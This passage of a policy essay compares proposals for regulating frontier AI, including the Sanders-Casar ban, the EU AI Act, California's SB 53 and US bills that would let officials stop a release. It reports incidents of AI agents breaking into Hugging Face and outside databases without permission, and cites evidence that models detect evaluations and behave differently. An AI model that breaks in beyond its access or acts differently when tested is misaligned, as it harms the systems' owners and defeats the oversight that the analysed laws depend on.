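Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a proposal for such a halt on 3 September 2026 and introduced their bill on 23 September. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' statement, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, covering systems that only match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks and systems easily modified to do so. The earlier wording would have given developers of existing models much more reason to worry.

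*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also stop work on advanced AI, meaning systems whose training takes 10^25 or more computing operations. That is a tenth of the computing threshold in SB 1047. The halt would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. It would have no fixed end date, and a president who disliked the department could prolong it by leaving posts empty. Like other thresholds based on training, this one would miss models that improve by computing for longer when they answer.

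After the halt, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order companies to modify dangerous systems, disconnect them from the internet or disable them. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. The sponsors compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action forcing a company to dissolve.

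Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The endorsements show that some people close to the work are frightened. Their fear deserves attention, but it is not evidence that this bill would make anyone safer. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supports action on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

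The bill went to committee and was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won majorities in the next Congress in the November 2026 elections, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain while Republicans hold the White House. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. It would then compete with narrower proposals, some of which would let officials stop a dangerous model without requiring every developer to seek approval.

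### The EU's early law

The European Union's AI Act is the main real-world example of legislating early, although it does not license general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The draft dealt mostly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and negotiators had added such a chapter by the time they reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

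The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure at which the American bill would impose a halt. In Europe, though, the developer must notify the Commission but doesn't need its permission to release the model. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

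Separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, come closer to an approval rule. A supplier must complete a formal assessment before putting such a system on the market, though in most cases it does this itself. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect and postponed them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys, they now begin on 2 August 2028. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply, and that some member states had been slow to appoint the responsible authorities. It also wanted to reduce the cost to business.

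The postponement supports those who warned against early rules. Legislators imposed duties before anyone had worked out in detail how to meet them, and firms that prepared on time spent money to meet a deadline that was then postponed. Firms that did nothing were better off, and they may remember this when the next deadline approaches. Developers of general-purpose models had a similar but milder problem, because the code of practice explaining their duties appeared only about three weeks before the duties applied.

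But the timetable is also a good argument for starting early. The Commission took more than five years to go from a proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models. If it had waited until 2026 for better evidence and then moved at the same speed, it would not have had those powers until 2031. Instead it acquired them within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody drafting the Act in 2021 had anticipated. The original draft missed the most important models, but legislators could add a chapter instead of starting a new bill because one was already under way.

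It is harder to judge how well the Commission will use these powers, because it has held them so briefly. The Commission took about two years to fine the social network X after opening a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. A power to withdraw a model will be of limited use if the Commission needs that long to decide.

### An approver without criteria

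When the European standards were late, legislators could postpone the duties and companies kept selling their products. Under a licensing law, the same delay would be much more serious, because nobody could lawfully release a new model until the regulator knew how to assess one. The hardest objection to requiring approval now is that an office with no agreed criteria has only two consistent policies. It can refuse every application because no developer can prove that a general-purpose model is safe, or approve them all because no official can say exactly what is wrong with any of them.

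The regulator might also treat applicants differently depending on who they are. *Bern notice*, a Blaze Media opinion column on the Sanders and Casar plan, describes politicised decisions as a greater worry than incompetence. Its evidence of incompetence is weak, consisting largely of losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak, the national railway. The worry about politics is better founded, because when criteria are vague, rejected applicants cannot easily show that officials treated them unfairly, and favoured applicants have little to fear from scrutiny.

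The American bill shows how hard the criteria are to write. It would ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. All of these are matters of degree. Almost any language model can write a convincing lie, and a chemistry textbook gives a weapon designer some help. Depending on how literally it is read, the ban could cover chatbots that millions of people already use or nothing at all. The sponsors would leave the detail to the new department and halt advanced development while it writes the rules.

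One reply is that regulators can develop criteria after the law demands them. The 1962 drug law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the Food and Drug Administration did not define that phrase in its regulations until 1970. The agency kept deciding applications in the meantime, and the requirement encouraged companies to run better trials. But doctors already knew in 1962 how to run a controlled trial, and a trial tests whether one drug helps people with one condition. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to show that dangerous abilities are absent across an enormous range of uses, and nobody has a test for that.

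Approval could rest on narrower questions than whether a model is safe in general. A regulator could ask whether the model helps novices plan a biological attack more than a search engine does, whether its safeguards withstand a fixed period of attack by expert testers, and whether someone could steal its weights. It could set a pass mark for each, approve a model for a limited time or group of users, and tighten the marks as tests improve. Advocates have tried to draft similar rules. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, examines the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, model legislation that would have created a permit system with defined levels of risk and a federal office to run it.

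This reply answers the objection for dangers that people can name and test. Setting the pass marks would involve political judgment about how much extra help to a would-be attacker is tolerable, but drug regulators make similar judgments about side effects. For dangers that nobody has thought to test, the regulator would approve models without knowing the risks, much as developers release them now. If officials had good tests for the dangers they could name, they could use the same tests to decide when to stop a release, without requiring approval for every model. Licensing would add a default of refusal when the results are unclear. Whether that default is worthwhile depends on how often the results are unclear and how many of the refused models would have been harmless.

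## The case for access first and powers later

Nobody can say how often test results are unclear, or how many refused models would have been harmless, without first testing many models. People who favour access first argue that a government that does not know which models are dangerous should put off burdensome limits, because it may limit the wrong ones. In their view, the same ignorance is a reason to adopt measures that produce evidence and impose little burden, such as testing access, and the less a government knows, the more it gains from them. Legislators should then use the findings to decide whether they need stronger powers and what those powers should require.

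The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, accepts much of this argument. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument depends on two claims, that access is cheap and that stronger powers will follow if the findings justify them. The first is much easier to defend.

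### Process and substantive regulation

The argument depends on the distinction between substantive limits on what developers may do and process rules on how they do it. Casper and colleagues give an example from the food industry, where banning an ingredient is a substantive limit and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Limited understanding can justify postponing the ban, but they say that "the exact opposite applies" to the label, since people most need nutrition facts when they know little about what they are eating.

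The distinction also changes how much a badly drawn threshold matters. Suppose a law uses computing power to identify dangerous models and covers a harmless one. If the law forbids the model's release, the public loses a useful product. If it only requires registration, the developer fills in an unnecessary form, which Casper and colleagues consider a negligible burden. They are right about that mistake, but a threshold can also miss a dangerous model. A registration rule would then collect no evidence about the model, and officials who relied on the register might conclude that nothing below the threshold needed attention.

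Testing access can become a heavy burden on companies if it delays release. Letting officials examine a model for a week before release is a light burden for a company that spent months training it. But if the tests can run for three months and the company must wait for them, the requirement restricts release almost as much as a substantive limit would. Anyone who defends access on the grounds that it burdens companies only lightly should therefore accept a deadline for the testers.

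### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 process objectives for governments, none tied to a particular risk. Under nine of them, developers would register their frontier models and document such things as their risk assessments, security, use of computing power and procedures for shutting a model down. Two more would make these documents likely to be read, by giving regulators the full versions and the public redacted ones, and by allowing courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. Another is for governments to set up institutes that study risks and evaluate systems. The other three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reports of serious incidents.

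A duty to document dangers gives companies a strong reason to fix them. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. A company may therefore be safer in court if it never investigates a problem closely. The duty removes that advantage, because the company has to write the danger down and knows that a judge may read about it.

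Testing covers only a small part of this programme. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues counted that the UK had met only one of the 15 objectives, which was to have an institute, while the EU had fully met nine and partly met five. No UK law required developers to give the British testers incident reports or risk assessments, so the testers depended on what companies chose to share and what they could find themselves.

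Developers might object that this is too burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments and staged releases. A company might also fear that the evidence would lead to stricter rules. They answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, and that nobody should protect a democracy from information about what it is consuming. This is a convincing reply to a company, but in giving it they also concede that nothing in the 15 objectives ensures that stricter rules will follow.

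The seventeen researchers who had called in 2024 for a high evidentiary standard came to a similar view. In July 2025, they and three co-authors who had worked on the California report made much more specific proposals, and this time they disclosed industry ties. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release by both developers and outsiders, and they wanted the conditions of each test made public. A reassuring result means little if the developer paid the testers, gave them three days and could stop them from publishing bad news. They went further on information about safety practices, arguing that companies should be required to disclose it to the public as well as to governments, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice a harm.

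They also asked for legal protection for independent researchers. To learn whether a safeguard prevents misuse, a researcher has to try to defeat it, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. In 2024, a group of 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour for such work. Another proposal was for governments to tighten controls on the suppliers of biological materials. This did not depend on evidence about AI, because it would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker had used a chatbot.

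### From the California report to SB 53

The California report, which Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047, took no position on any bill. Bommasani and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies publish information about their systems and independent evaluators check it. Their historical cases explain why they wanted the checks, since tobacco companies suppressed independent research and the energy industry documented the risks of climate change internally. Bommasani and colleagues did not claim that AI companies have the same motives. They also recommended protecting whistleblowers and expected incident reports to show whether an existing regulator could already deal with a problem or needed new authority.

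Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, put much of this into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with structured transparency to build evidence for future regulation. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 1047 used the same figure, which is a crude measure but does less damage in a law about disclosure. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, which largely answers the worry about startups.

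These large companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks the rules can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in that group, this is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, well below the EU's maximum fine.

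SB 53 implemented more of "trust" than of "verify". None of its main duties lets the state test a model, so it takes the disclosure step but not yet the access step. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that legislators left out the outside audits that had been in SB 1047, although Wiener expected them to return. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) found that late amendments also narrowed which employees can claim whistleblower protection. Early drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that under the final version, the Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

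OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during the reporting duty's first year. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The threshold covers a developer's loss of control over a model if it results in death or bodily injury, and few computer break-ins injure anyone. Legislators wrote the definition for the disasters they imagined, and it excluded incidents that might warn of one.

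Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma. It describes how hypothetical risks became documented in the year after the law passed, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks. But according to the study, California still needs to find better ways to evaluate models, get fuller reports of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this study and the California report, so the study's praise for "trust but verify" comes partly from someone who helped to design the approach, which also makes its account of the gaps more persuasive. The incidents show that the risks grew, but not that the law helped officials to see them.

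California has since begun moving towards stronger oversight. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, though Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither requires developers to have an audit. On 18 November he released recommendations that go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists state safety standards, compulsory independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. Alondra Nelson, one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations, had signed the 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard.

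Supporters of access first predict roughly this sequence. California began with disclosure, learned more, and within eleven months of the law taking effect, Governor Newsom was asking for stronger powers. But the law did not require anyone to report the best-known piece of evidence, a break-in. The recommendations are also not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

### Promises made in advance

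An if-then commitment is meant to settle the response before the evidence arrives. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, promised a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025 the company reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need them. Bommasani and colleagues write that it released Claude Opus 4 in May with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that they were necessary.

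The commitment worked even though the tests were inconclusive, because Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason to act. A promise that applied only once the danger was certain would not have required the company to act. But Anthropic itself wrote the condition, judged whether the model met it and chose the response. A company can also withdraw its own promise, as Anthropic did in 2026 with a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

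A government could put such a commitment into law. For example, if official testers find that a model helps novices plan a biological attack much better than a search engine does, a statute might let the regulator order new safeguards and delay the model's release until a second test shows that they work. Legislators would have to define "much better", set a deadline for the tests and decide what happens if the results are unclear. The law could win support both from people who fear that the next model will give such help and from people who think no model ever will and so expect the power to go unused.

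Access first can mean two different policies. One specifies in advance which findings will give regulators which powers. The other starts with testing or disclosure and leaves any stronger rules to later political decisions. California's SB 53 takes the second approach. Its only built-in means of strengthening the rules are recommendations and reports to the Legislature, which may ignore them.

Leaving the matter open lets legislators respond to dangers they did not foresee, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Fixed triggers can become outdated, and developers may train their models to score just below them. But under an open-ended policy, legislators decide what counts as enough evidence after they know which companies new rules will burden, and those companies can argue for a higher standard each time. A legislature that fixes the standard in advance can still amend it, but opponents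 then have to argue openly for breaking a promise.

### The four links

Critics of access first say that it only postpones the choice between acting early and waiting. Access can prevent a harm only if tests reveal the danger, the finding comes before the harm, it reaches the people who decide, and those people have and use the authority to act. If any of these conditions isn't met, the government is in the same position as one that never tested, except that it may feel safer. Even if each condition is usually met, all four will be met at once less often.

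Tests can miss a danger because of constraints such as too little time or too few experts, or because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Bommasani and colleagues cite new evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, which could lead testers to underestimate the harm a model would do in use. They describe these effects as benign so far.

Governments may have little time to act. Anthropic released its next model three months after warning about it, and few legislatures can pass a law that quickly. The November recommendations face the same problem. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people think AI could train a more powerful successor without human help as soon as the summer of 2027. If California moved at the pace of SB 53, a bill signed that autumn would take effect in January 2028. The paper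 still calls it premature to give up on policy, and the forecast may well be wrong. But a government that waits for evidence before it starts drafting a law needs a long warning.

A timely finding can also reach only people who cannot act on it. Under SB 53, developers can file incident reports and summaries of internal risk confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Confidentiality probably makes the reports franker, and it helps keep some useful details from attackers. But legislators, who would have to approve any stronger power, may not see the evidence for it. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to send them its first annual report on serious incidents until 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect.

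The most obvious gap is the lack of authority to act. A year before Newsom proposed emergency shutdowns, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a law modelled on SB 53 would give the federal government no special power to respond if it learned through transparency rules that a catastrophe was imminent and had to act quickly. UK AISI and CAISI are in a similar position, because they can only try to persuade a developer.

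The links also affect one another, which complicates the objection. A regulator that can act on a finding is likely to get faster answers from companies, so authority may strengthen the earlier links. It may also weaken them if developers share less with an office that could use the information against them. Access can also be useful without government action. A developer that learns of a flaw from outside testers can fix it voluntarily, and many would want to, since a disaster would also harm the company.

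### Whether testing relieves the pressure

Postponing stronger rules is more worrying because a testing scheme might reduce the political pressure for them. After each alarming incident, ministers can point out that experts are already examining the models. Companies can mention that a government body tested their product, and customers may take this for approval. An institute that depends on voluntary access also has a reason to avoid demanding powers that would upset the companies. Casper and colleagues had a related worry about the 2024 call for evidence. They thought its milestones were so vague that people could use similar arguments as tokenism to obstruct action.

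A weak first law can also prevent a stronger one later. In February 2026, when the Trump administration wanted a uniform federal policy to replace state rules, Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard. If Congress had copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, California could not have adopted the shutdown power that its governor now recommends.

California legislators dropped the audits in 2025 and returned to the subject a year later, though without making them compulsory, so the state's record does not show that a light law removes the demand for a stronger one. But the escapes and break-ins of 2026 would have created pressure under any law or none, which makes them a poor test of what happens in a quiet year. The danger of complacency is probably greatest when tests keep finding nothing alarming, either because the models are safe or because the tests are bad.

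### The reply that later choices would be blind

Supporters of access first can answer that every alternative also depends on tests. A licensing office needs them to set its criteria, and people who want to wait for proof of marginal risk need them to learn whether that risk exists. Even the November recommendations, which would give California real powers, rely on independent testing at each stage. A government that rejects access first because it only postpones the choice will still face that choice later, with less evidence.

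This reply correctly shows that governments should get access now, whatever they intend to do next. But supporters of access first still need separate reasons why governments should wait before giving themselves any power to act on what they find.

The best argument for access first is political. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, so insisting on the stronger bill might have left California with nothing. Companies may also be more open with testers who cannot punish them, although this is hard to measure. Supporters can also argue that legislators write better rules once they have seen some test results. That is a good reason to postpone broad limits on what developers may build or release, but a much weaker reason to withhold a power that officials could use only after their own tests had found a specific and serious danger.

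## The case for access with a narrow power to stop a release

A legislature can grant the power to stop a release in the same law that requires access. Officials would test each new frontier model before its release and could stop the release if they found one of a few grave dangers, such as serious help with a biological weapon. All other models would be released after testing. Because legislators would already have decided how grave a danger must be to stop a release, officials could act within days of an alarming result.

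With a narrow power to stop a release, testers would look only for dangers named in the law, which are the ones they are most likely to have usable tests for. Unlike under licensing, developers would not have to prove that a model is safe. But the power would not cover a danger nobody had thought to name.

### Stopping a model without a dedicated law

The US government has already cut off public access to frontier models without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued. Access ended on 12 June and returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's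 draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reconsider.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, thought the episode showed the need to deal with such risks in a transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate way. That is a good argument for a narrow power to stop a release, even for people who distrust regulators. In the United States, the realistic alternative seems to be a government that improvises such a power, rather than the government with no power over releases that they may prefer. A statute can specify what officials must find before they act and let the company appeal. It would end the improvising only if it also barred officials from using other laws to stop releases.

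### The American proposals

The American AI Security Act comes closest to combining access with a power to stop a release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026, and it was referred to two House committees. As MeriTalk describes the bill, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, access to a covered model before releasing it or a substantially modified version. They would also have to share information about the model's training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to judge whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the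 government missed its deadline.

In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Gottheimer complained that President Trump's June order, which set up voluntary reviews, lacked "real teeth". He also thinks private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His point about clearances is persuasive for biological weapons, where much of the relevant research is classified. But the NSA also conducts cyber espionage, so developers may worry about what else it would do with a model good at breaking into computers.

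Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, introduced in July, would also give the NSA access. Developers would have to supply a model's weights and operating details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Those that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available. The minimum for a full year would be $36.5 million, far less than the hundreds of millions it can take to develop a leading system. Another Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board with access 45 days before release, which would leave time for a six-week experiment with volunteers that Warner's 21 days would not.

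Warner's bill also avoids the computing threshold that Newsom criticised in SB 1047. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). A small, specialised model would count if it were dangerous enough. But a developer might not know whether the law applied until someone had run the tests that the law is meant to require.

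The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has been negotiating a different bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters report from September, says developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also hoped to let the government block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test their products, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. Nobody had published the bill's text by mid-September, as Stan noted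 in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026). The talks have since stalled, and the Republicans lose their Senate majority in January.

Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report any such risk to the department. To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal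 judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could suspend one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the text in November as an early, private draft.

The Great American AI Act, by contrast, would not have made developers wait for approval. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published it as a discussion draft in June. Frontier developers would have had to publish a report on each new model by the day they released it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The largest would also have had to publish a safety framework and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. CAISI would have gained a legal basis and $100 million a year to evaluate models and write voluntary standards, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes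 new federal AI governance framework* reports. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) defined acceptable risk mitigation partly by a system's "anticipated benefits", so a very useful model could presumably carry more risk than a less useful one.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill's stop power would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not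 agreed to the changes. Her version would add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors, and would override only weaker state laws.

| Proposal | Who decides | What the evidence must show | If the government is late | How long a stop can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | A need for changes, in the NSA's judgment | The developer may release the model | Until the developer carries out the recommendations |
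| Senate negotiators' draft | The government, with a right of challenge in federal court | That the model is unsafe, by a test not yet agreed | Undecided | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from one of three causes | The model stays available | No limit reported |
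| Great American AI Act draft | The developer | Nothing before release beyond the developer's own published report | Release does not wait for the government | No stop before release |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The model stays available | No limit reported |

The Senate negotiators' draft and Anthropic's both involve a federal court, but at different stages. In the Senate draft, the government blocks the model and the company sues, so the model stays off the market during the case. In Anthropic's draft, the government has to sue before it can block the model, which stays on the market in the meantime. If the case lasted three months, the Senate draft would delay a harmless model by that long, and Anthropic's would leave a dangerous one in use. A judge could shorten either period with an emergency order, but would have to decide on even less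 evidence.

### Whether this is licensing under another name

Opponents of regulation can reasonably say that the American AI Security Act comes close to licensing. A developer would have to submit its model, wait up to 60 days and then do what the NSA recommended. Gottheimer says the bill "isn't about stopping AI", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, but for a company waiting for clearance, the effect might be the same. If a developer substantially modified its model four times a year and each review took the full 60 days, the reviews would take 240 days in total. The company could presumably keep selling the previous version during that time, which would limit its losses, but the public would still have to wait for a better model.

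Gottheimer's bill differs from licensing because it sets the regulator a deadline. If the regulator does nothing by then, the developer can release the model, whereas a licensing law would keep it off the market. American drug law already treats clinical trials this way. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration and can generally start after 30 days unless the agency objects, though it needs the agency's approval before it can sell the drug. A great deal of medical research has gone ahead under the rule for trials.

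A deadline protects developers from a slow regulator, but the regulator could still make unreasonable demands. The NSA might recommend a filter on questions about dangerous viruses, which a developer could install in a few weeks. Or it might recommend that the developer first prove no novice could misuse the model. Nobody can prove that, so the recommendation would amount to refusing a licence. To keep the power narrow, a law would need to require officials to name the capability they had found and a safeguard that would satisfy them, and let a court review whether the demand was reasonable.

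### Whether the threshold is too high to use

People who want stronger regulation have the opposite complaint, that officials will never be able to use a narrow power in time. This complaint is strongest against the word "imminent", which appears in both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. An unreleased model has not yet helped anyone make a weapon, and even after release, an attacker would need materials and months of work. A court could easily conclude that a disaster several steps away is not imminent, however terrible. With open weights, the danger might become imminent only after thousands of people had copied the model, when an order to stop the release would achieve little.

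The figures in Anthropic's draft are less of an obstacle than they seem. Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But the draft's test is the risk of harm on that scale, so officials could rely on an incident that did little damage if it revealed the ability to do much more. They could try to argue this about the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, but it would be hard to persuade a judge, because they would have to predict what a similar attack might do to a hospital or a power grid. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that the draft's language mirrors California's SB 53, whose definition of a reportable incident excluded that break-in.

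Anthropic has an obvious interest in these details, since the law would regulate it. A company that had lost nearly three weeks of access to its best models, as Anthropic did in June, would naturally want a high threshold, a judge and a ban on action by other agencies. The draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to please the developer. The draft would also override some state laws, including some of California's, although Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their authority in the absence of "a strong federal law".

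Despite these weaknesses, the draft would oblige Anthropic to submit to outside tests and give the government an explicit way to stop its products. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who does not work for Anthropic, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. There is also a good argument for involving a judge, since a president could use an unchecked stop power to punish a company he disliked. The imminence requirement is harder to defend, because a judge could protect a company from abuse just as well under a lower standard.

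### One inconclusive test under two bills

Suppose testers want to learn whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. They compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only a search engine. The volunteers with the model do somewhat better, but the groups are small and the difference could be due to chance. No volunteer tries to make anything, so the testers cannot tell whether a better plan would lead to a working weapon. They report that they cannot rule out meaningful help. Developers have already reached similar conclusions about their own models, so a regulator should expect more of them.

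If the developer gave the NSA access on 1 March under the American AI Security Act, the first review period would end on 31 March and the extension on 30 April. By then the NSA could recommend stronger filters and a limit on who can use the model for advanced biology, and the developer would generally have to adopt both before release. The NSA would not need to establish that the model was dangerous, so uncertainty would count against release. If the NSA was still analysing the results on 1 May, however, the developer could release the model without the safeguards, and the same uncertainty would count in favour of release.

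The sudden change would give both sides bad incentives. A developer could answer questions slowly and hope that time ran out, unless the law started the review period only once the NSA had everything it needed. The NSA could protect itself by sending a long list of cautious recommendations on the fifty-ninth day. That would make the deadline much less useful to developers, and the recommendations might have little to do with what the tests had found.

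Under Anthropic's draft, an independent evaluator would run the same test. A biological weapon is one of the three dangers the draft covers, and it could clearly kill more than 50 people. But evaluators must report within 72 hours only if they determine that a risk is imminent, and an evaluator who cannot rule out a risk has not determined that one exists. The developer might publish the result in its own report on the model without it ever leading to a request to a judge. The model would be on sale the whole time, and if the Commerce Department did go to court, the developer would probably win by pointing to the small groups and the other obstacles an attacker faces.

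The same evidence would therefore probably lead to extra safeguards under one bill and an unrestricted release under the other. Both bills make the same assumptions about biology and would let the government stop a dangerous model, but they differ on who has to prove what, and on what happens when nobody can. A legislature that adopts a stop power has decided to act before the evidence is conclusive, but it still faces a smaller version of the evidence dilemma because it must decide how much evidence to require.

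### How much proof, and for how long

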